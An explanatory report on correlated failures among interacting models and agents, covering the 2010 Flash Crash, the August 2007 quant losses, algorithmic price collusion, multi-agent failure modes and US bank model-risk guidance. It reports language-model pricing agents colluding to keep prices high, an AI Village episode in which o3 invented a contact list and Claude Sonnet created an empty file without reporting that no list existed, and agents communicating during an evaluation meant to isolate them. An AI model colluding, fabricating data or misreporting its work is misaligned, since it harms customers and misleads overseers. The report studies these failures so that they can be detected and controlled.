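Between 2:32 and 2:45, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors reducing their longer-term holdings, including the fund, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the fund, sales would have been roughly 45,000, slightly less than purchases. These figures suggest that the fund's order was decisive but don't prove it, because the other investors might have traded differently if prices had not been falling.

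Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual E-Mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before it in *The Flash Crash*. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms often take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves. This only speeds up small changes in a calm market, but in a falling market it deepens the fall and leaves slower market makers with losses, which gives them a reason to hold smaller positions and absorb less selling. The researchers could not measure the cost to market makers directly because the CFTC closed off academic access to the data after their first results came out.

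US authorities later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, or placing orders he did not intend to fill in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions combined with a large order that the seller executed in a particularly disruptive way, as FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports.

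Traders normally keep a share's price the same across exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Another explanation for the crash is that this trading broke down, and Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* presents what it calls suggestive evidence that it did. A breakdown would have left a large seller with only the buyers on one exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares that first showed a mismatch were the first to fall.

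These accounts differ over which firm or activity was to blame, but they are partly compatible, because a large order does more damage when fewer buyers can reach it. None of them depends on a program having malfunctioned. The fund's program had a volume target and no price limit, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they normally did.

### Pausing the market

Regulators built on the success of the five-second halt. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Market-wide circuit breakers existed before the crash, but none was triggered on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, with an auction to restart trading so that buyers and sellers return together instead of racing to trade first.

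A pause ended the crash in the E-Mini because the exchange stopped all trading in it, so nobody could sell until buyers had had time to return. Pauses made the crash worse in individual shares because market makers stopped separately, and each one that stopped left customers still able to sell but with one fewer buyer. A firm cannot stop trading for everyone by improving its own model.

Flash crashes have continued despite trading halts. INSEAD Knowledge lists flash crashes in 2013, after hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House on the Associated Press's Twitter account, and several in 2019. Only a sudden price movement triggers a halt, so halts offer little protection when losses build up over several days across hundreds of shares.

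### The quantitative funds' losses in August 2007

Losses of that sort hit some of the most successful hedge funds in August 2007. These funds used statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). With equal amounts on each side, a fund should neither gain nor lose much when the whole market moves. In the second week of August, many lost heavily while the market was rising.

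Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. If Rᵢ is yesterday's return on share i, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares, the strategy's weight on share i is

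ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N.

They calculated its returns without borrowing, then with positions worth eight times the fund's capital.

| August 2007 | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy with 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% | 0.04% |

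A fund following the leveraged strategy would have lost more than a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, its daily returns for the week would have added up to a loss of only 1.7%. Many real funds had already cut their positions and missed much of Friday's recovery.

Khandani and Lo think the losses began when at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on subprime mortgages. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the shares it had sold short, which raised theirs. Any fund with similar positions lost money on both. The quick recovery supports this explanation, because prices would not have recovered if investors had learned something bad about the companies.

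The funds did not need to copy each other to hold similar positions, because their models were trained on the same historical data and tended to find the same patterns. Many funds also used risk software from the same few suppliers. Competition had made the funds more fragile too. As more money went into the strategy, its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so by 2007 a fund needed almost 9:1 leverage to earn what it had earned with 2:1 in 1998.

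Higher leverage also turns a small loss into a large forced sale. Take a fund with $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares and $400 million of short positions, whose lenders allow no more than 8:1. If prices move 1% against it on each side, it loses $8 million. It may then hold only 8 × $92 million, or $736 million, of positions, so it has to close $64 million of them. That is 8% of the total. In general, with leverage L and a loss of r on its positions,

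share of positions the fund must close = L × r.

If 8% cuts by all the similar funds push prices another 1% against them, the second round of cuts is as large as the first, and the losses continue. At 2:1 leverage, the same initial loss would force each fund to close only 2% of its positions. The limit protects lenders against one fund's failure, and each fund that obeys it reduces its own risk. But lenders calculate the limit taking the next price as given, even though that price depends on how many other funds are obeying the same limit.

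Past data would have given little warning. Khandani and Lo simulated their strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and found no sign of stress. Perhaps fewer firms then combined this strategy with others that could force them to sell, or the strategy was less crowded. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs' chief financial officer described price moves of 25 standard deviations for several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day should practically never happen, so the risk estimates must have been wrong.

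The simulation covers one simple strategy, and Khandani and Lo warn that their evidence is indirect. They cannot tell whether the first seller had to sell or chose to. Their later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), uses transactions data to refine the timing. They conclude that funds reduced their positions throughout July, that the larger wave of selling began on the morning of 6 August, and that market makers withdrew temporarily, starting on 8 August. This withdrawal would have made each sale move prices further, much as in the Flash Crash.

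### Risk that changes when everyone acts on it

Five years before these losses, Danielsson and Shin described the general problem in *Endogenous Risk* (2002). They distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, from endogenous risk, which the system's own members create or amplify. A roulette player can estimate the odds from past spins because bets do not affect the wheel, whereas a poker player's results depend on how the other players respond. They argue that banks were measuring risk as if they were playing roulette.

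Their main example is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and swayed so much that its owners closed it for more than 18 months. The engineers had allowed for the weight of the crowd. People also push slightly sideways as they walk, but these pushes nearly cancel out when thousands of people walk independently. Once a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further in the same direction. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly with each extra walker up to 156, then rose sharply with ten more. Testing the bridge with one person, or even 100, would not have revealed the problem.

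Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many investors used portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell, in amounts set by a formula, to limit their total loss. The formula works if the investor is small enough to sell without affecting the price. By one estimate, investors had about $100 billion in such programs, or 3% of the market. When prices fell by around 10% over three days, the formulas called for about $12 billion of sales, but investors had sold only $4 billion. When the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash, traders could see that a large amount of selling was still to come.

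Value-at-risk limits can have a similar effect. A bank whose estimated loss exceeds its limit has to sell, and if other banks have similar holdings and similar models, their sales raise volatility and push the estimates higher still. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) formalizes this feedback by defining risk as a fixed point, a level of risk that, when traders perceive it, leads them to act in ways that produce exactly that level. The feedback is a reason to freeze value-at-risk multipliers, as regulators did in March 2020. Banks that suddenly needed more capital might otherwise have sold assets into the falling market to reduce their requirements.

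Danielsson and Shin acknowledge that when traders hold varied positions and follow different strategies, one trader's sale is often another's opportunity to buy, and ordinary statistical methods work well. Risk becomes endogenous when traders react to prices, their reactions move prices, and many of them have taken the same side of the market. A lender or fund would therefore need to know what others hold, which it cannot learn from its own data. Danielsson and Shin recommend that stress tests at least include how other institutions would respond to the same shock, rather than assume that they would not react.

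Such a test is much harder to build than an ordinary one because the tester has to guess how firms will behave in conditions they have never met, and a wrong guess can make the result worse than no guess would. Regulators face another difficulty, which VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* calls a fallacy of composition. If they require every bank to adopt the best available method of managing risk, the banks become more alike, and sales that are prudent for each bank can make a crisis larger.

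### Pricing models that learn not to compete

When trading models react to each other, prices may move too much. Pricing models can do less noticeable harm by settling at prices that are too high. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a week if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 that week. Undercutting is clearly better against a rival that never reacts. But if the rival responds with two weeks of competitive prices, the undercutter gains $50 once and then loses $40 in each of the next two weeks. Both shops therefore earn more by keeping prices high, and their customers pay more than they would under competition.

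Human managers can reach such an arrangement by agreement, which competition law forbids. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could reach it without communicating. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate Q of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

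new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program has no built-in rule about cooperating or retaliating. But if the situation includes the prices both sellers charged last time, the program can learn which responses to a rival's price cut are more profitable.

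In simulated markets where these programs competed repeatedly, they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it with temporary price cuts, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when Calvano and colleagues gave sellers different costs or demand, changed the number of sellers, or added various kinds of uncertainty.

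A simulation still leaves out much of a real market. A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge and needs very many trials, and a real shop would lose money while its program experimented. Customers' habits and competitors' products would also change before the program finished learning.

Language models weaken that objection, because they start with general knowledge and need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set language-model agents to price products in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, though nobody had instructed them to collude. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The agents appear to have avoided price cuts partly to keep from starting a price war. Fish and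 colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions.

Besides keeping prices high, models can avoid competing in every product by dividing the market between them. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to supply and the total supply determined each price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) looks at collusion between different language models, which matters because real competitors may not buy from the same supplier. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks at ways to reduce collusion.

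A company's own validation is unlikely to catch this behaviour. If the validator tests a pricing model on past data, rivals' prices are fixed and cannot respond to a cut. If the company runs the model live, the model earns more profit than expected, which looks like success. Approving a language model gives little assurance about the price it will set, because a change of wording in the instructions can alter the result. A more useful test would run the model against others that react, force one to cut its price for a round, and check whether the others retaliate and then raise prices together.

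Algorithmic pricing does not always raise prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the arguments in its favour. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use pricing algorithms adjust rents faster to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Better forecasts may also make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose one of the two shops in the example forecasts that next week's profits will be double the usual level. Undercutting would gain it $100, while the two weeks of punishment at normal demand would cost only $80. A shop that can predict busy weeks therefore has more reason to undercut the other.

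### Would AI traders behave differently from people?

Financial crises also happened long before computer trading, often because investors copied each other. Economists call it herding when people ignore their own information to follow the crowd. In a laboratory-style experiment by Federal Reserve staff, language models acting as traders herded less than people do. If the result holds in real markets, AI advice could reduce some bubbles and panics.

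Less copying between traders would not have prevented the losses of August 2007. The funds involved were already following their own models, and they ended up with similar positions because those models had learned from similar data. A hundred traders who each ask the same language model to analyse the same news may all sell at once without looking at each other's trades. An experiment on herding measures how traders weigh other people's decisions against their own information, so it doesn't show how similar their independent conclusions would be.

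A column on the website Models and Risk argues that AI could make crises faster and more vicious, and that the authorities may be unprepared. It suggests that central banks connect their own AI systems directly to those of financial institutions, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically when markets are under stress. Automatic lending would act within seconds, as the Chicago exchange's halt did. But once traders' models had learned what triggers the lending, they might take larger risks because of it, and the central bank's rule and the traders' models would then be reacting to each other.

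## AI agents working in the same environment

AI agents can affect each other through anything one agent can change and another can read, such as messages, files, calendars and customer records, whereas pricing and trading models react to each other mainly through prices.

Suppose the lender's fraud, collections and customer-service teams each start using an AI agent. The fraud agent investigates a suspicious payment, finds nothing wrong and writes "account cleared" in the customer's file. The collections agent takes this to mean that the customer has paid off an overdue debt, and cancels the reminder calls. The fraud agent's note was accurate, and a test of that agent alone would have marked it correct. A fraud score is harder to misread than a note, because it is a number with a fixed definition and software can reject values outside the allowed range.

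Agents also choose their own actions. A credit-limit model can only produce a credit limit, so a validator knows what kind of output to test. An agent with email, a database and a web browser can combine them in more ways than a validator can list. An agent can adjust to other agents during a task, without retraining. If a collections agent answers urgent requests first, a customer-service agent may soon mark every request as urgent.

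Some connections between agents don't appear on any diagram. If ten agents can read and write files in one shared folder, the lender's records may show ten links, one from each agent to the folder. But each agent can influence the nine others through those files, which makes 90 possible one-way links. The lender may not learn which of these links matter until one agent acts on a file another agent left there.

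### Six ways a group of agents can fail

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on these problems for the Australian government. In the first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consider agents that all belong to one organisation. They argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and describe six ways such a collection can fail. The examples in the table are theirs and are all hypothetical.

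| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Later agents build on one agent's mistake | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 on a chart. Other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks for the larger number |
| Communication failure | Agents misunderstand each other or lose information | One agent reports that an electricity substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
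| Monoculture collapse | Agents that use similar models share a weakness | Five fraud agents with the same base model all miss a new kind of fraud |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | A planning group adopts one agent's preference for social media and drops better sales channels |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises their price by 250%, which kills demand |
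| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense | Agents for different business units settle on a compromise that suits none of them |

A test of one agent could have caught the misread chart. The games console example is a clearer case of system-level failure, because the large order made sense at the old price and the price rise made sense given the forecast demand. The six types also overlap. The substation example involves both an ambiguous word and an agent that failed to consider how another would interpret it. The list helps an organisation look for problems, but it doesn't show which are most common.

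### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, email and memory, and they share a group chat. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes how four agents each spent more than eight hours searching for a list that did not exist. Gradient Institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account of this case.

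In mid-2025, the agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts, which it had made up, and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that it held 93 contacts, instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list was real, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox. They searched for four days until a person stopped them, although people had repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. The agents ran for only two hours a day at the time, so the search took up nearly all their working time.

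Testing o3 alone could have exposed the original fault. According to Tekofsky, o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, then treated it as fact. The shared file system made this much harder to correct, because an agent that doubted o3 could look for the file, and finding it would seem to confirm the claim. Using models from different companies did not prevent the problem. Recording who created the file, and from what source, might have prevented it.

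Tekofsky describes such events as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a controlled experiment. Tekofsky also reports that agents had improved greatly by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, for instance, had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Sharing information could also help the agents. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent kept playing the game it started with.

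### How reliable is a long task?

Agents often work on tasks with dozens of steps, so a small error rate per step can add up. If each step succeeds with probability r, errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = rⁿ.

An agent that succeeds on 99% of steps completes a 50-step task 60.5% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to succeed on about 99.8% of steps.

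This calculation is often too pessimistic. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error message and fix the fault. Errors also tend to cluster in hard tasks. If an agent never errs on the easy half of its tasks and succeeds on 98% of steps in the other half, its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 68% of tasks.

A second agent can raise reliability by checking each step. Suppose it catches and corrects 90% of errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 50 steps rises to 95.1%. But if both agents use similar models, some of the first agent's errors will look right to the second as well. Let p be the error rate per step, b the share of errors that no checker of this type can see, and c the share of the remaining errors that each checker catches. With k checkers that otherwise work independently,

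P(success) = [1 − p × (b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵏ)]ⁿ.

| Checkers on each step | No shared blind spot | 30% of errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| One | 95.1% | 83.1% |
| Two | 99.5% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 86.1% |

When copies of a checker share a blind spot, the first provides most of the benefit and the rest add almost nothing. If the lender instead used one checker from a different model family, and this halved the blind spot to 15%, the success rate would be 88.9%, higher than any number of copies of the original checker could achieve. However, models from different companies often share errors too.

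*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to make agents more reliable without improving each one. If three agents each get 1% of steps wrong independently, at least two are wrong on only 0.03% of steps, so a majority vote would complete 98.5% of 50-step tasks. If 30% of each agent's errors are shared by all three, the completion rate falls to about 85%.

It may also be optimistic to assume that a checker catches 90% of visible errors. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a study by Barrak in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Checkers also raise false alarms. One that wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps would interrupt 64% of otherwise faultless 50-step tasks.

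### When agents persuade each other

The calculation for voting assumes that each agent reaches its answer on its own. Agents that discuss a question first may give up correct answers to agree with the others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case study in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents later in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance.

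Medical systems have the same problem. For *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts separately classified failures in 330 cases. Their agreement on whether a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts can therefore recognise this failure reliably when they read the discussion, but their agreement doesn't show how often it happens.

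*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error among agents somewhat like an infection. Let β be the strength with which an error passes along each link in one round, and δ the rate at which agents drop it. The matrix A records which agents are linked, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), measures how well the network carries an error. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ.

This works like the loop-gain test for models that retrain on each other's data. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If five agents all talk to each other, ρ(A) is 4, so the error grows by about 10% a round (1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1). If four of them talk only to the fifth, ρ(A) is 2 and the error shrinks by 10% a round. The agents are equally gullible in both arrangements, so testing one agent's gullibility can't show whether the group will correct an error or spread it.

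However, a central agent isn't always safer. *From Spark to Fire* found in its experiments that errors quickly reached almost every agent when one agent relayed messages for the group, and built up more slowly when there was no central agent. If an error passes twice as easily along each link to the central agent in the example, β × ρ(A) rises to 0.4 and the error grows there too. A central agent helps if it checks messages before passing them on, but if it relays everything, it gives errors a short route to the whole group.

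### What goes wrong in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent systems. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. With help from six expert annotators, the researchers identified 14 types of failure and sorted them into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking.

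Roughly one failure in three involved poor coordination between agents, according to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report. Agents drifted away from the task, withheld information, failed to ask for clarification or acted inconsistently with their stated reasoning. The systems' own checks were often superficial. Confirming that a program runs, for example, doesn't show that it does what the user wanted. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to one system, its success rate improved by 15.6%.

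These systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not remove all the failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. The AI Village suggests that better models remove some failures, such as inventing contact lists. But Bu and colleagues' experiments with chains of models showed that better models can't use information they never receive.

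*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in discussions between agents that lasted several rounds and ended in a wrong answer. The classification can help developers spot a failing discussion early. But it leaves out discussions that ended correctly, so it can't show how often agents make the same mistakes and still reach the right answer.

### When does a team beat a single agent?

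To test whether teams of agents do better than single agents, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how much the best and worst team structures changed the average success rate on each set of tasks, relative to a single agent.

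| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news about a merger while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used up much of its budget on messages about a task that needed hardly any discussion.

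Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Of the study's findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical tests. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks. The number of exchanges also rose faster than the number of agents. The researchers' fitted curve implies about 24 exchanges for three agents and 69 for six, so if the computing budget is fixed, each agent has less of it for its own work. A company that pays for extra computing when it adds agents might get better results than the study did.

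Kim, Gu and colleagues also compared how teams with different structures handle errors. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step combined their outputs without comparing them. Agents in decentralised teams debated, those in centralised teams reported to a coordinating agent, and those in hybrid teams did both. The failure ratios below are calculated from the average success rates.

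| Structure | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also cautions against using these figures as ratios of failure probabilities in a formula. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the averages in the table imply. Once they accounted for other measures of coordination, trace-level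 amplification had no significant effect on success.

Checking still reduced some kinds of error. Single agents omitted relevant context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But teams also made errors that a single agent can't make, such as misunderstanding each other's messages. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated communication rules.

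Nothing in this study's independent teams compared the agents' answers, so their results do not show what voting would achieve. The study also does not show that mixing models solves the problem. In a small trial on web searches, centralised teams that mixed models did an average of 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the strong model. A lender that wants a more varied set of checkers may therefore have to accept a weaker set.

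### Who can correct a failure between agents?

An organisation that owns every agent can change any of them, but many agents will interact with agents that belong to others. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report therefore sorts systems by how much control the agents' owners share.

In the first tier, one organisation controls every agent, but the system can still fail without any agent exceeding its own permissions. Suppose the lender's customer-service agent may read credit files but its marketing agent may not. If the marketing agent asks for a customer's file and the customer-service agent sends it, the marketing agent gets the data without opening the file itself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The lender can prevent it by checking, at each step, whether the person or team behind the original request has permission.

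The lender could also make agents fill in forms instead of writing free text. A form with separate fields for "fraud investigation closed" and "debt repaid" would have prevented the misunderstanding over the cleared account. An agent can still enter a false value, so the lender would need to check important entries against its own records.

The second tier covers agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, as on an online marketplace. Their owners may want different things, and sellers' pricing agents may learn not to compete. The marketplace operator can see every seller's prices, so it is better placed than any one seller to detect and stop this.

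In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. One agent can pose as many different agents and use these false identities to recommend itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the Australian government's summary of the work, sets out two responses. An organisation can restrict what its agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards. The second option needs shared systems for confirming identities and reputations, and these are not yet widely available.

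An organisation can enter a higher tier without noticing. A lender may have designed its customer-service agent to talk to people, but once customers send their own agents to negotiate, the lender no longer controls every agent in the conversation. US banks can't use SR 26-2 for guidance on this because it excludes AI agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, classifies failures by the agents' goals rather than by who owns the agents. A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as keeping prices high.

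The foundation also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, be unable to trust each other's commitments, or adapt to each other in unstable ways. Small changes to a network of agents can have large effects, and competition can favour harmful behaviour. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connections between agents create new openings for attackers. In 2025 the foundation acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

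### When separate tests are not separate

Testing agents in isolation works only if they are isolated, and that separation can fail. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated.

Undetected contact between agents can make a test look far more precise than it is. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,200 times and sees harmful behaviour in 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the estimated rate is 8.3%, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. But if the runs formed 12 groups of 100, and all the runs in a group went the same way, the company saw only one harmful group out of 12, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

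## What bank model-risk rules require, and whether they can catch system failures

From 2011 to 2026, SR 11-7 was the main official guidance on models at US banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It is a good test of whether rules focused on single models can catch failures between models, because the supervisors who wrote it knew about the problem. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's covering letter, told banks to manage model risk "both from individual models and in the aggregate".

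### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Validation under SR 11-7 had three core elements: an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring after launch, and outcomes analysis, such as a back-test. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change to it.

All three elements apply to one model at a time. A validator could complete them for the lender's fraud model and then for its credit-scoring model without running both models on the same application.

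The guidance also covered aggregate model risk. According to the FDIC version, this risk depends on interactions and dependencies among models, on shared assumptions, data or methods, and on anything else that could affect several models at once. That list includes most of the ways models can fail together inside one bank. For example, a credit-limit model that uses a fraud score depends on the model that produced the score, and three models supplied by the same credit bureau share data.

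SR 11-7 also told developers to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. This instruction is in the section on development, so the job fell first to the team that built the upstream model. That team is well placed to run the test before a release, but only if it knows who uses its output.

A firm-wide inventory could supply that information. SR 11-7 called for each bank to put someone in charge of one, partly to help evaluate aggregate risk. But it said only that it was "useful" for the inventory to show where a model's inputs come from, including other models. Without those links, a bank can use the inventory to count its models but not to find which ones a faulty score will reach.

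The supervisors also warned banks not to take too much comfort when a model's estimates match those of a benchmark model, although a match is evidence in the model's favour. If both models tend to miss the same hard frauds, their agreement that an application is honest is much weaker evidence than one would expect from their separate validation reports.

Senior managers had to report to the board on aggregate model risk, and internal auditors had to assess whether the bank's framework could deal with it, but neither group had a method to follow. For back-tests, SR 11-7 specifies which period to use, how often to compare forecasts with outcomes and what to do when the outcomes fall outside the expected range. It mentions aggregate risk, or models in the aggregate, seven times but describes no test, statistic or limit for it.

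The guidance was formally nonbinding, but banks had reason to treat it as rules. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the guidance tied many of its provisions to "supervisory expectations" and did not rule out enforcement by supervisors. The Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

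### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The table compares the parts of the old and new guidance that matter most for system-level failures.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
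|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods. Simple arithmetic doesn't count, nor does rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
| Aggregate risk | Banks should consider it | Assessing it is "sound practice" |
| Effect on downstream models | Developers should evaluate it | No equivalent sentence |
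| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Inventory | A specific party should keep a firm-wide list | Keeping a list is "common industry practice" |
| Agreement with a benchmark | Evidence in the model's favour, with a warning against false comfort | Benchmarking is an option, with no warning |
| Reports to the board on aggregate risk | Expected regularly | No equivalent sentence |
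| Plans for losing a vendor's model | Expected | No equivalent sentence |
| Banks covered | All, though the FDIC generally exempted those with under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank doesn't comply | Unclear | No supervisory criticism |

The definition of aggregate risk is nearly the same in both documents. SR 26-2 also states that a good inventory contains enough information to manage model risk in aggregate. The agencies therefore still recognise the problem, but they removed the one sentence in which they told developers to test for part of it.

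The narrower definition of a model in SR 26-2 can leave out the rules that connect models. The lender rejects any application that either its fraud model or its credit-scoring model flags, which lets through at most 500 of the 10,000 frauds. If it rejected only applications that both models flagged, between 500 and 1,000 frauds would get through, although neither model had changed. The rule for combining the flags is a line of ordinary software with no statistical theory behind it, so it isn't a model under SR 26-2. Under the older definition, banks were often unsure whether such tools counted.

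Under SR 26-2, banks should also match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. One suggested measure of reliance is the size of the portfolio the model covers. That measure could understate the importance of a model that mainly feeds other models. Suppose the lender has a small model that estimates whether two customer records belong to the same person. It approves no loans and covers no portfolio, but the fraud, credit-scoring and collections models all rely on records merged using its estimates. SR 26-2 allows a bank to count those downstream uses when it judges materiality, but doesn't call for it.

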